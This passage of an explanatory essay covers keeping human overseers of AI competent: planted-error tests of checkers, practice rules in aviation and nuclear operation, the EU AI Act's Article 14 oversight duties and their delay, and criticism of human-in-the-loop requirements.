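To measure capacity, an organisation could plant known errors in work it has already verified and ask staff to find them unaided. Bainbridge opposed making a computer fail artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, but planting errors in a separate test avoids that problem. Even a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases is too small to reliably detect the loss that the model predicts in a single period, because its standard error in *d′*² is about 0.8 and the predicted loss is 0.37. Staff who find the planted errors may still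 miss other kinds.

Testing the tool alone on the same cases would also help. A falling score would show that the tool no longer worked well. If people using the tool did worse than the separate scores of person and tool predict, they might be deferring to it or relying on the same evidence. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a tool to different teams in random order and repeatedly testing everyone without it. This could separate lost skill from the other changes that complicated the Polish colonoscopy study.

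### Rules that require practice

Aviation regulators have mostly encouraged manual flying without measuring it. According to Gan and Gan, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines in January 2013 to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and had little ability to find out how often they flew by hand.

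The binding minimum is low, requiring an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. Neither this rule nor the guidance addresses the skills that faded most in the simulator studies, keeping track of position and working out which instrument to trust. A pilot can fly by hand every week and still leave all the navigation to the computer.

US rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, which keeps them familiar with the plant. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events that almost never occur on ordinary shifts, using a simulator where necessary. Gan and Gan would adapt this scheme for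 people who check AI's work, but would base the amount of practice on how many errors the checkers can find rather than on hours served.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or ignore the output when necessary. They must also be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 26 requires organisations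 using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including some in the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. For AI in machinery, the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendment.

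Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers much of what a supervisor needs, including a way to stop the system in a safe state. But it sets no time limit for any of the abilities it lists, and a stop button is useful only to someone who can decide to press it in time. The Act also doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, as Gan and Gan point out.

The duty concerning automation bias is weaker still. Experiments have found that instructions don't prevent this bias, so awareness of it is probably not enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts so much of the duty on the companies that provide AI systems that it doesn't deal properly with causes in the design and the workplace. The paper also argues that awareness is hard to enforce. Even if a regulator confirms that a company warned its staff, it can't easily check whether they were thinking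 of the warning when they accepted a bad recommendation.

### Blame without control

Critics of rules that require a human in the loop say that this person may be blamed for a system they can't control. Three US law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that regulators often insert people "sloppily", in ways that set both the person and the whole system up to fail. They cite one count of more than 40 government policies in the United States that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

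The usual mistake in adding a person to an automated system has been called the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator worried about a machine's weakness adds a person who has the matching strength, and assumes that the combination will have the strengths of both. But the person's strength may depend on time, information or practice that the new job doesn't provide.

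The crash in Tempe only partly fits the criticism. The supervisor chose to watch television, and paying attention would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had removed other protections, and a rule that only required a person in the seat would not have restored them.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate person and machine as one system, as some rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices already do. They don't conclude that lawmakers should stop requiring people, but they want them to begin by stating what the person is for. A person may be there to correct errors, give reasons for a decision, treat someone with dignity, slow a process down or be accountable for it. Someone who explains a benefits decision to the applicant can do that job well without being able to spot a faulty calculation. If the law expects the same person to catch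 the fault, the organisation has to provide the time, information and training to do so.
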